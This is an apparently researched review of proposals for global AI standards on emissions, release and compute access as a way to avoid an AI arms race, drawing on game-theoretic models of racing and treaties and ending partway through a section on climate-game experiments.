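# International standards for AI emissions, model release and compute access as a way to avoid an AI arms race

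## The proposal and the terms it uses

Governments and companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many of those who study or take part in the competition call it an arms race. Some proposals would ease the pressure with common rules on how to count AI's greenhouse gas emissions, what developers must do before releasing a powerful model, and who gets to use the computing power such models need. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) argue that coordinated global standards for emissions, responsible release and equitable access to computing power are critical to avoiding an AI arms race. The four computer scientists, based in Copenhagen, first posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

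### Compute, emissions, release and access

In AI, *compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, and also the amount of calculation this takes. Training, in which a developer fits a model to data, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The trained model also needs compute to answer users' questions.

*Emissions accounting* means the rules for deciding which greenhouse gas emissions belong to an AI system, a company or a country, and for calculating them. Someone has to choose a *system boundary*, meaning the list of activities to count. The list might include only training, or also use, cooling and chip manufacturing. Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that the same training run would emit nearly twenty times as much in India as in Sweden.

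A developer *releases* a model when it lets outsiders use it. It may sell access to a service that it can monitor and switch off, or it may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once the parameters are published, nobody can recall them. Responsible release means meeting certain conditions before and during release, such as testing the model, documenting it and trying it with a few users first.

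*Compute access* is the ability to use computing power, whether by owning data centres, renting capacity or receiving an allocation. *Benefit sharing* offers less: others receive services, income or the use of finished models, but not the means to build a rival to the most advanced ("frontier") models.

### The argument from sustainability

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues begin by arguing that a handful of corporations in a few countries can afford to build frontier models, and that they build them to sell more of their own products. Others have responded with large investments. They list a $52 billion three-year plan from the Chinese company Alibaba, an $11 billion technology fund from a Chinese state bank and €20 billion from the European Union for AI "gigafactories", all from a single year. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compare this to the cold war because countries are adding computing capacity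 even where its near-term purpose is unclear.

Their diagnosis classifies AI by climate awareness and resource awareness. Climate awareness is recognition of AI's environmental impact. They define resource awareness as recognition of the costs and missing infrastructure that keep people out of AI development, and distinguish it from using resources efficiently. The two measures give four quadrants. State-of-the-art AI, meaning the large commercial models, is low on both. Green AI, which covers compressed and otherwise efficient models, is high on climate awareness but low on resource awareness. They also note that compression can make a model less fair or less robust. Inclusive AI, which works on privacy, bias and fairness, is high on resource awareness but low on climate awareness, partly because privacy protections add computation. Sustainable AI would be high on both. They place these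 categories by judgement rather than measurement, and concede that one could dispute whether efficiency amounts to climate awareness at all.

The argument depends on the claim that pursuing either kind of awareness alone backfires. Low-carbon data centres draw on clean electricity that poorer countries lack, which the authors call a double penalty for countries already short of compute. Efficient models lead to more use, a rebound effect the authors illustrate with the cheap models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Wider access requires more energy and hardware. The authors also admit that when a country pursues sovereign AI, trying to own or control the computing power and models it depends on, it may broaden participation and feed the arms race at the same time. This admission is awkward because equitable access is one of the remedies they propose.

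The paper uses Karl Marx's distinction between base and superstructure to explain why the pattern persists. The base of a society is the material side of production, and the superstructure is the law, politics and culture that rest on it. For AI, the base consists of raw materials, hardware, energy, money, labour and knowledge, and the superstructure consists of regulation, education and the stories people tell about the technology. Each shapes the other, and together they tend to preserve the existing order. In the paper's hypothetical example, export restrictions force a hardware producer to rebuild its supply chain at higher cost, while the restricting side justifies the ban in terms of security and responsible innovation and tightens its own hold on the hardware. On this view, international standards belong to the superstructure, so the owners of the base will have a large say in writing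 them. The paper suggests that the workforce may offer a way out, because AI researchers are part of the base and what they choose to measure and publish can start to change the rest.

Hence their framework, Climate and Resource Aware Machine Learning (CARAML), begins with individuals and works outwards.

| Level | What CARAML recommends |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Judge a model's performance relative to the resources it used; search for the best trade-offs between performance, climate and access; publish models and data |
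| Research community | Register large experiments in advance; add sustainability reports to conference papers; hold hybrid conferences |
| Industry | Work with universities; disclose environmental impact in a standard form; accept a cap on AI's total carbon emissions |
| Governments | Require impact assessments for AI; bring solutions from poorer countries to richer ones; fit policy to national conditions |
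| Global action | Set common standards for ethics, safety and performance; widen access to computing, models and training; fund joint research on shared problems |

The paper treats carbon emissions mainly as a matter for industry and covers compute access in a separate entry, which proposes a "Right to Sustainable Compute". Its entry on global standards mentions neither. All fifteen measures are intended to deter the race, but the paper singles out joint research as an antidote to arms-race rhetoric.

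The paper argues for a link between standards and racing, but it offers no model, experiment or historical comparison to test whether a standard changes how hard anyone competes. Its data cover the concentration of supercomputers, investment and conference papers, and the emissions of large models.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues respond to alternative views about AI's footprint. In 2022 David Patterson and colleagues at Google predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues reply that Google's 2024 environmental report showed emissions up 13% in a year and 48% above the company's 2019 baseline. This only partly answers the prediction, because a company's total covers much more than training. Other researchers have found that efficient hardware kept the footprint of the whole information and communications sector roughly constant,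 but Bakhtiarifard and colleagues argue that efficiency is not enough. They know of no widely held view against their own position. But even if they are right about carbon, counting it in the same way might not persuade two rivals who fear each other to slow down.

### Standards, pledges and treaties

How much a "global standard" could do depends on whether it is a technical standard, a voluntary pledge or a binding treaty. A technical standard for data centre emissions specifies how to count them. Companies may adopt it because customers ask for comparable figures, but it does not require anyone to emit less. A voluntary pledge adds a promise, such as halving those emissions in ten years, but a company that breaks it suffers little beyond damage to its reputation. A binding treaty makes the promise an obligation between states under international law, although a state can still stay out,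 withdraw or cheat. The European Union's AI Act, which Bakhtiarifard and colleagues offer as a first attempt at global standards, is legislation by a single bloc, so its lessons for an agreement between rivals are limited.

### Three things that go by the name of a race

People who talk of an AI race may mean a competition in spending. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a contest over which groups, state or non-state, can best gather the resources to build AI infrastructure and large general-purpose models. This sense is also the closest to the Copenhagen paper, which puts US private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion, nearly twelve times China's.

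Others mean cutting corners on safety. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives a precedent from before the AI boom. Under schedule pressure, developers of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect the same pressure to shorten the time for making advanced systems safe and to draw money and people away from that work.

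The third meaning is military rivalry, in which states fear each other's weapons and adopt AI to keep up. It overlaps with the commercial contest, since the same data centre can serve both civil and military purposes. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) lists the blurring line between civil and military technology among the trends behind a race increasingly treated as a matter of national security.

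The three proposed standards would affect some of these races more than others. A cap on emissions would discourage spending, and conditions on release would discourage corner-cutting. The standards would have little effect on military rivalry, since armed forces don't need to offer their models to the public and have little wish to admit foreign inspectors. For judging the proposal, it is therefore useful to leave weapons out and define an AI arms race as competition among states or companies in which each spends more or takes more risk because it fears the others will get ahead.

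### Is it an arms race at all?

The term "arms race" has had critics from early on. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from those of talking as if there were one. They warned that both the race and the rhetoric could encourage developers to skimp on safety and raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for other descriptions that might encourage cooperation. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the US defence think tank CNAS, predicted a blurry line between civilian and military uses of AI, and many arms races rather than the single contest between the United States and China that the press expected.

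Scharre tested the term "arms race" against a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who used it for abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. Scharre compared these rates with an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Although this is a share rather than a growth rate, it supports the inference that AI spending did not amount to an arms race, because doubling it would have raised total spending by less than 1%. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition".

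The Pentagon's request for AI funding alone, however, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 30% a year, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. (The request evidently covers less than the $5 billion estimate did.) So by Wallace's test there is no arms race overall, but there could be one within a small part of the budget. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which means that one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. He also told TIME that he worried a lack of regulation or treaties could lead to a dangerous arms race in future.

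A separate objection concerns who is racing. In *The most dangerous fiction*, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real contest as one among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Transformer reports that China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. American firms have invoked China to argue against regulation at home, including a California bill that would have required safety tests before release.

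This evidence has limits. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. Published plans reveal little about secret ones, so Rendall and colleagues judge China only by what it says and does in public. The Transformer article itself reports that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to build AGI.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make a different argument against the metaphor. They argue that competition over AI has no finish line and that leaders don't keep their leads, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model out four months later. They grant that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted decades, since those depend on factories and tacit skill.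 AI that improves AI is a harder exception, because it might let a small lead compound. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, take the possibility more seriously and think its early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. This disagreement affects how developers would view a standard that calls for pausing to run safety tests. If leads are brief, a developer loses little by complying, but if leads compound, it may think that complying means losing.

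Some officials, by contrast, regard the race as a fact. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that a race for global dominance is under way, and Arbel and Tokson quote Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins". A Hoover Institution working paper on AI and global security (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the superpowers.

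The officials' belief that they are in a race matters more to the proposal than whether it is true. A government that fears falling behind will spend more and tolerate more risk even if its rival is not racing, and the rival may then start to race. Rendall and colleagues warn of this, as do Arbel and Tokson. The belief may also block the standards meant to prevent a race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), talk of an arms race limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

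### What the evidence has to support

The proposal depends on four claims: that states and companies can agree on the standards, that they will then follow them, that following them reduces the incentive to race, and that someone will detect breaches and impose penalties that hurt the violator. One claim can be true without the next being true. For example, companies might all adopt a common method for counting carbon and still build as fast as before.

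Bakhtiarifard and colleagues assume the third claim, which needs to be assessed separately for each standard. An emissions limit might bind the leading developers, or it might merely favour those with plentiful clean power. A release rule could reassure a cautious developer that it will not lose the market by waiting, provided its rivals wait too. The effect of compute access is the hardest to predict, because a country with a guaranteed share may see less need to build its own, or may use that share to enter the race.

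Enforcement is the last step, but it affects all the earlier ones, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat undetected has a reason to cheat first or not sign at all.

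## What models of races and treaties predict

Economists and political scientists study arms races and environmental treaties with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model lists the players, their options and how much each player values every outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Modellers can use this method to show what must be true for a common standard to weaken the incentive to race, but they cannot use it to forecast what the Chinese government or OpenAI will do.

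### Two kinds of agreement problem

Many writers treat an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons but disputes that it fits AI. In the example, a country loses 1 point by building the weapons and takes 2 from its opponent if it gets them first. A country that builds alone therefore gains 1, and its opponent loses 2. If both build, each ends with −1, and if neither builds, each ends with 0. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end with −1 instead of 0.

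A coordination game is easier to solve, because the players mainly want to make the same choice, as drivers do when they pick a side of the road. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models choose in strategic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, standard-setting as a coordination game, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each player will cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same.

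The proposed standards involve a mix of these problems. Agreeing on a common method of counting emissions is largely a coordination problem, although companies may favor methods that make their own emissions look lower. A cap on emissions, or a rule that delays release until tests are complete, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that ignores it while others obey gets ahead. Agreement on how to count emissions is therefore weak evidence that the same parties could agree on a limit.

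Some recent models give little reason to expect states to limit AI development voluntarily. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both states cut safety to the lowest workable level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states expect to lose by deploying AGI but deploy it anyway because going second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. However, the security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* omits disasters that strike both sides, and including them can make restraint worthwhile.

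### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

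In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if the figure exceeds 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety, while a higher μ, which makes skill matter more than risk-taking, increases it.

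The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for a few values:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the race is dangerous only if a weak team wins. When all capabilities are known to every team, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so close races are the dangerous ones. This matters for release standards that require developers to publish what their models can do, and perhaps for emissions reports, which a rival could use to estimate how much compute a company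 used. Disclosure might reduce the danger when one team has a clear lead, but increase it when the race is close.

In this model the highest score always wins, which is implausible for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each side a probability of winning. For side *i* it is e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)), where *k* is each side's capability minus its safety level, *m* measures how decisive a lead is, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and 65% when *m* = 6. As *m* rises, a side gains more by cutting corners, and risk generally increases. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless *m* is high. In the paper's simulation with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer above about *m* = 6.

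Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik illustrates the opposite case, in which a public success sped up a close rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases don't test it.

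In one extension of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. This affects who must sign, since a release rule that binds only the front-runner would leave the problem in place. The model assumes that research budgets are fixed and that no state can stay out, so it covers cutting corners on safety but not the race in spending.

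In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move, so successful habits spread. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves faster, at speed *s* (here a speed, not a safety level), but loses everything with probability *p*. When the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, only speed and risk matter. Two unsafe developers each do worse than two safe ones if (1 − *p*) × *s* is less than 1, that is, if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Unsafe habits still spread as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

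If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, those limits are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without a rule, and below 33%, welfare in the model is highest when everyone chooses speed. A safety rule helps only between the two limits, and that range widens as more teams join. The result favouring speed at low risk is questionable because Han and colleagues define welfare as the racers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race.

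### Leaders, laggards and new entrants

Wider access to compute would change the gap between competitors. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3. At level 3 it can deploy safely and without fail. Below that, it can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is dangerous, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and minus the degree of enmity (again between 0 and 1) if it loses. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

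Whether it is safer for the laggard to catch up depends on its chance of winning. A laggard with almost no chance gives up. One that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But a laggard that is behind, hostile and still able to win has reason to gamble. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by taking a short cut. The leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Under these assumptions, giving compute to a desperate but capable laggard could make the world safer, while giving it to one that had dropped out could bring it back into the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to justify manipulating the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may do more good.

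The same model shows that a partial safety improvement can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version when the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Just above that, the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader waits too. A safety advance that moves the chance from slightly above 17% to slightly below it therefore raises the overall risk, because the laggard starts to deploy. Where several equilibria exist, the reported result is the one with the least risk, so the finding does not depend on assuming a worse one. A release standard with weak tests could have the same effect if developers treated a pass as permission to deploy.

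*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader and a laggard can strike a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly offers peaceful technology to states that forgo the bomb. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without an outside authority. But when technological pre-eminence is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals falls in a middle range. The same condition applies to actual proposals to trade access for restraint.

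### A contest for compute

An illustration with invented numbers shows how standards could affect spending. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each buys compute at a price *c* per unit, and its chance of winning is its share of all the compute bought. A side that buys *x* units while its rival buys *y* expects to gain

100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*.

Each side keeps buying compute until another unit would cost more than it adds to expected winnings. When *c* = 1, each side buys 25 units and has an even chance at the prize. That chance is worth 50, which leaves each side with an expected 25 after paying for compute.

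If a shared standard raises both sides' cost per unit of compute to 1.25, perhaps through an emissions charge, each side buys 20 units and keeps an even chance of winning. The race uses a fifth less compute, but each side still spends 25. If only one side faces the higher cost, it buys 19.8 units to its rival's 24.7, and its chance of winning falls to 44%. Its net gain drops to 19.8, while its rival's rises to 30.9.

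Each side would therefore rather avoid the charge, whatever the other does. Each ends with 25 whether both comply or neither does, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both complied. Cleaner air benefits everyone, but governments gain nothing from signing unless they value lower emissions for their own sake.

A cap, by contrast, benefits both rivals, though each is tempted to break it. If both agree to buy no more than 15 units, the odds stay even and each ends with 35. If one cheats and buys 25, it ends with 37.5 and its rival with 22.5. An emissions cap would limit compute in this way only if both rivals used equally clean electricity.

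| Rules of the contest | Units bought by each side | Total | Net gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides, cost 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Both pay 1.25 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Only one pays 1.25 | 19.8 and 24.7 | 44.4 | 19.8 and 30.9 |
| Both keep to a cap of 15 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Five equal entrants, cost 1 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 40 of the prize split equally in advance | 15 | 30 | 35 |

Compute access affects the race by changing the number of competitors. Five equal entrants buy only 16 units each, but their total is 80, compared with 50 for two entrants. When two rivals already hold 50 units between them, a third gains from buying its first unit only if that unit costs less than 2. A scheme that cut a country's cost from 3 to 1 would therefore bring it into the race, whereas an allocation reserved for hospitals or universities would not.

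Sharing the benefits has the opposite effect. If the rivals set aside 40 of the 100 and split it equally whoever wins, only 60 remains at stake and each buys 15 units. If all 40 went to the loser, leaving the winner 60, winning would be worth only 20 more than losing and each would buy 5. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to lower enmity, since a loser with a share of the gains has less to fear. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to one such arrangement, a commitment by companies to share exceptional profits. In this contest, a standard for "equitable access" could therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending on whether it offers compute or benefits.

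The illustration also assumed too high an emissions charge, and a carbon price at ordinary levels would hardly slow the race. Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model produced 8,930 tonnes of emissions and took 30.84 million hours on specialised chips (GPUs). Assuming $100 a tonne and $2 a chip-hour, the carbon charge would be about $0.9 million and the chips would cost roughly $62 million. The charge would raise the cost of compute by about 1.4%, rather than the 25% in the illustration, and each side in the contest would buy 24.6 units instead of 25. Raising the cost by a quarter would take a carbon price of around $1,700 a tonne. These figures leave out emissions from making the chips and serving users, but those would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

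### When a pause could hold

The contest model does not account for the harm a catastrophe would cause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster, or pause. The harm from losing control of the AI can exceed the benefit of a safe victory. The result also depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. The model has four possible situations. If both states fear disaster enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race. In the third, each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will carry on alone. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake.

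Standards would matter most in the third situation, where mistrust is the obstacle and a credible test or inspection could provide the missing assurance. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and that near-equal capability favours racing. Sharing benefits would therefore make a pause easier to sustain, but helping a laggard catch up could make it harder.

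An agreement still has to hold when countries are tempted to cheat. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it is more stable the less the first defector improves its chance of winning, and the more the agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also considers inspections. In one example, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 1.0.

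Inspectors need only a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time to make it worse on average than pausing, because cheating brings 0.7 more than the pause if it succeeds and 1.5 less if it fails. If a follower needs 12 months to overtake a paused leader, inspectors have that long to reach the 32% threshold. At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The one-year catch-up time shrinks because countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after 12 months needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs only 5.7. Inspectors must therefore find violations faster, which raises the cost of monitoring until it exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. In Gan's main example, the pause reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months,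 while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit is 25.5 months.

Gan provides the clearest warning against equalising compute between rivals. A follower six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. No agreement would then be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring, although one could start if monitoring cost half as much. Rules that limit only the leader's monthly risk raise the global chance of catastrophe in the simulation from 80% to 97%, because they slow the leader late in the process, when its systems are most dangerous, and let an unrestrained follower catch up.

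The month counts are not forecasts, since Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the national payoffs for illustration. With the scenario's own, much higher risks of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. An agreement then becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The general point that growing stocks of chips shorten the time to respond does not depend on these numbers.

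Promises to share the benefits raise a different problem of trust, because the winner must keep its promise after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that knows whether it would exploit a decisive advantage and a rival that doesn't know. The state can signal restraint, but peaceful and predatory governments both want others to believe they would show it. Guaranteeing the loser 40% therefore reduces spending only if the loser believes it will receive that share.

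*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds a stronger case for voluntary pledges. In its model, developers choose whether to commit to safety, and only those who break a commitment are punished, by being slowed down. This improves safety in the middle range, where individual and collective interests conflict, without penalising speed where the risk is low. The arrangement resembles a release standard that companies adopt voluntarily but are punished for breaking. It requires someone who can detect breaches and slow the violator, which most pledges lack.

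### Why treaties stay small

Climate economists have long studied how to get countries to join treaties. In a 1994 paper on self-enforcing environmental agreements, Scott Barrett assumed that no world government can compel a state to join or comply. A treaty is then stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A country that leaves avoids the cost of cutting its own emissions but still benefits from other countries' cuts.

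In a simplified version with ten identical countries, each unit of emissions that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. If each country acts alone, it cuts 1 unit and ends with 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each cuts 10 units and ends with 50. But a country that leaves this treaty gets 81.5 if the other nine keep cooperating and cut 9 units each, so each country has an incentive to leave.

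Members leave the treaty until three remain. These three cut 3 units each and get a payoff of 11.5 each, the same as a member would get by leaving. A fourth would not join, because it gets 15.5 outside the treaty and would get 14 inside. Full cooperation would give everyone about five times the payoff of no cooperation, but the stable treaty achieves little of this gain.

Barrett's general result is that a treaty can attract many signatories when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway, but the stable treaty tends to be small when cooperation would add a lot. A member of an ambitious treaty gives up a lot, mostly for the benefit of others, and if it leaves, the remaining members do not reduce their own efforts enough to punish it.

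An emissions standard for AI would have this problem too. The theory is less discouraging for a pause or a release rule, because a group of three states out of ten is too small for a good climate treaty but might include every state able to build frontier models. However, a race adds a temptation to stay out that climate treaties lack, since a state outside an AI agreement may overtake its members rather than merely save money.

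In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a climate club as a remedy. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, for instance $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In simulations of the world economy, Nordhaus found that without penalties only coalitions making minimal emissions cuts were stable, while small tariffs could sustain a large coalition making substantial cuts. The tariff applies to all imports from outsiders, not just carbon-intensive ones, because its purpose is to give countries a reason to join.

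An AI club could penalize a country by withholding chips, cloud services or the use of frontier models. In the contest above, a penalty worth more than 2.5 would make one side keep to the cap of 15 as long as its rival did. But someone has to be in a position to impose the penalty, and in a two-sided race that can only be the rival. The penalty also works only on countries that need what the club controls, so members could threaten a country that rents all its compute, but a power with its own chip industry would lose little. The threat might also lead other countries to build such an industry, which is the sovereign AI that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues worry about.

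### How much rests on the assumptions

Most of these results assume that players calculate their interests correctly. The finding that extra competitors do harm depends less on this assumption, since it appears both in most cases of Armstrong's model, where teams calculate, and in the 2019 model of Han and colleagues, where they imitate. Barrett's free-riding result and Gan's 32% figure depend on it more. A government that overrates its ability to hide a programme may cheat when the odds are against it, and the missile race shows how far a state can misjudge its position. A government that cares about its reputation may also comply when the odds favour cheating.

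The models also tend to treat each country as a single actor. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, reduces the race to a series of interactions between the United States and China. If the racers are mainly companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and others argue, rivals in the same country do not need a self-enforcing treaty, because their government can fine them. A carbon charge would also work differently, because it is a cost to the company but revenue to its government. A government determined to win could return the money as a subsidy, which would cancel even the charge's modest effect in the contest.

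The models of corner-cutting depend most on the assumption of a single prize. Those of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues all end the race with one winner, whereas Arbel and Tokson deny that AI has a finish line. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, partly relaxes the assumption by counting the returns that investors earn during the race. In the 2019 model of Han and colleagues, such returns reverse the usual outcome. When the final prize is far off and income from current products matters more, safe behaviour spreads on its own unless the risk is low, and how well others detect unsafe work matters more than speed. Han and colleagues even see a case for encouraging risk-taking under these conditions.

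The model of a contest for compute also applies when there is no single winner. The same formula describes two companies that divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their compute, so costs, entrants and shared benefits have the same effects. Gan's shrinking deadline, however, depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, because a country could use it before either side reaches the final stage. If only finishing first mattered, a follower that cheated in Gan's main example would overtake the paused leader but still lose, because the leader would restart on schedule and finish first.

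## What experiments, crisis games and surveys show

Most models of races and treaties assume that players work out their best move. Researchers can check this by paying people to play similar games under rules that differ in only one way. If groups that are allowed to talk do better than groups that aren't, talking is probably the reason. It is harder to judge how far such a result applies outside the laboratory, because the players are mostly students who have perhaps €20 at stake and answer to no parliament or army.

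### Paying towards a common target

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game that mimics negotiations over dangerous climate change. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing all of it. Half the groups reached the target when that risk was 90%, and groups generally failed when it was lower.

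Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, set the risk at 50% and added inequality and communication. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three "poor" players, leaving them with €28 each, and nothing from three "rich" players, who still had €40 each. Players in some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they planned to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

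| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each cell had only ten groups, so these differences are rough estimates. Even the rise from two successes to six narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

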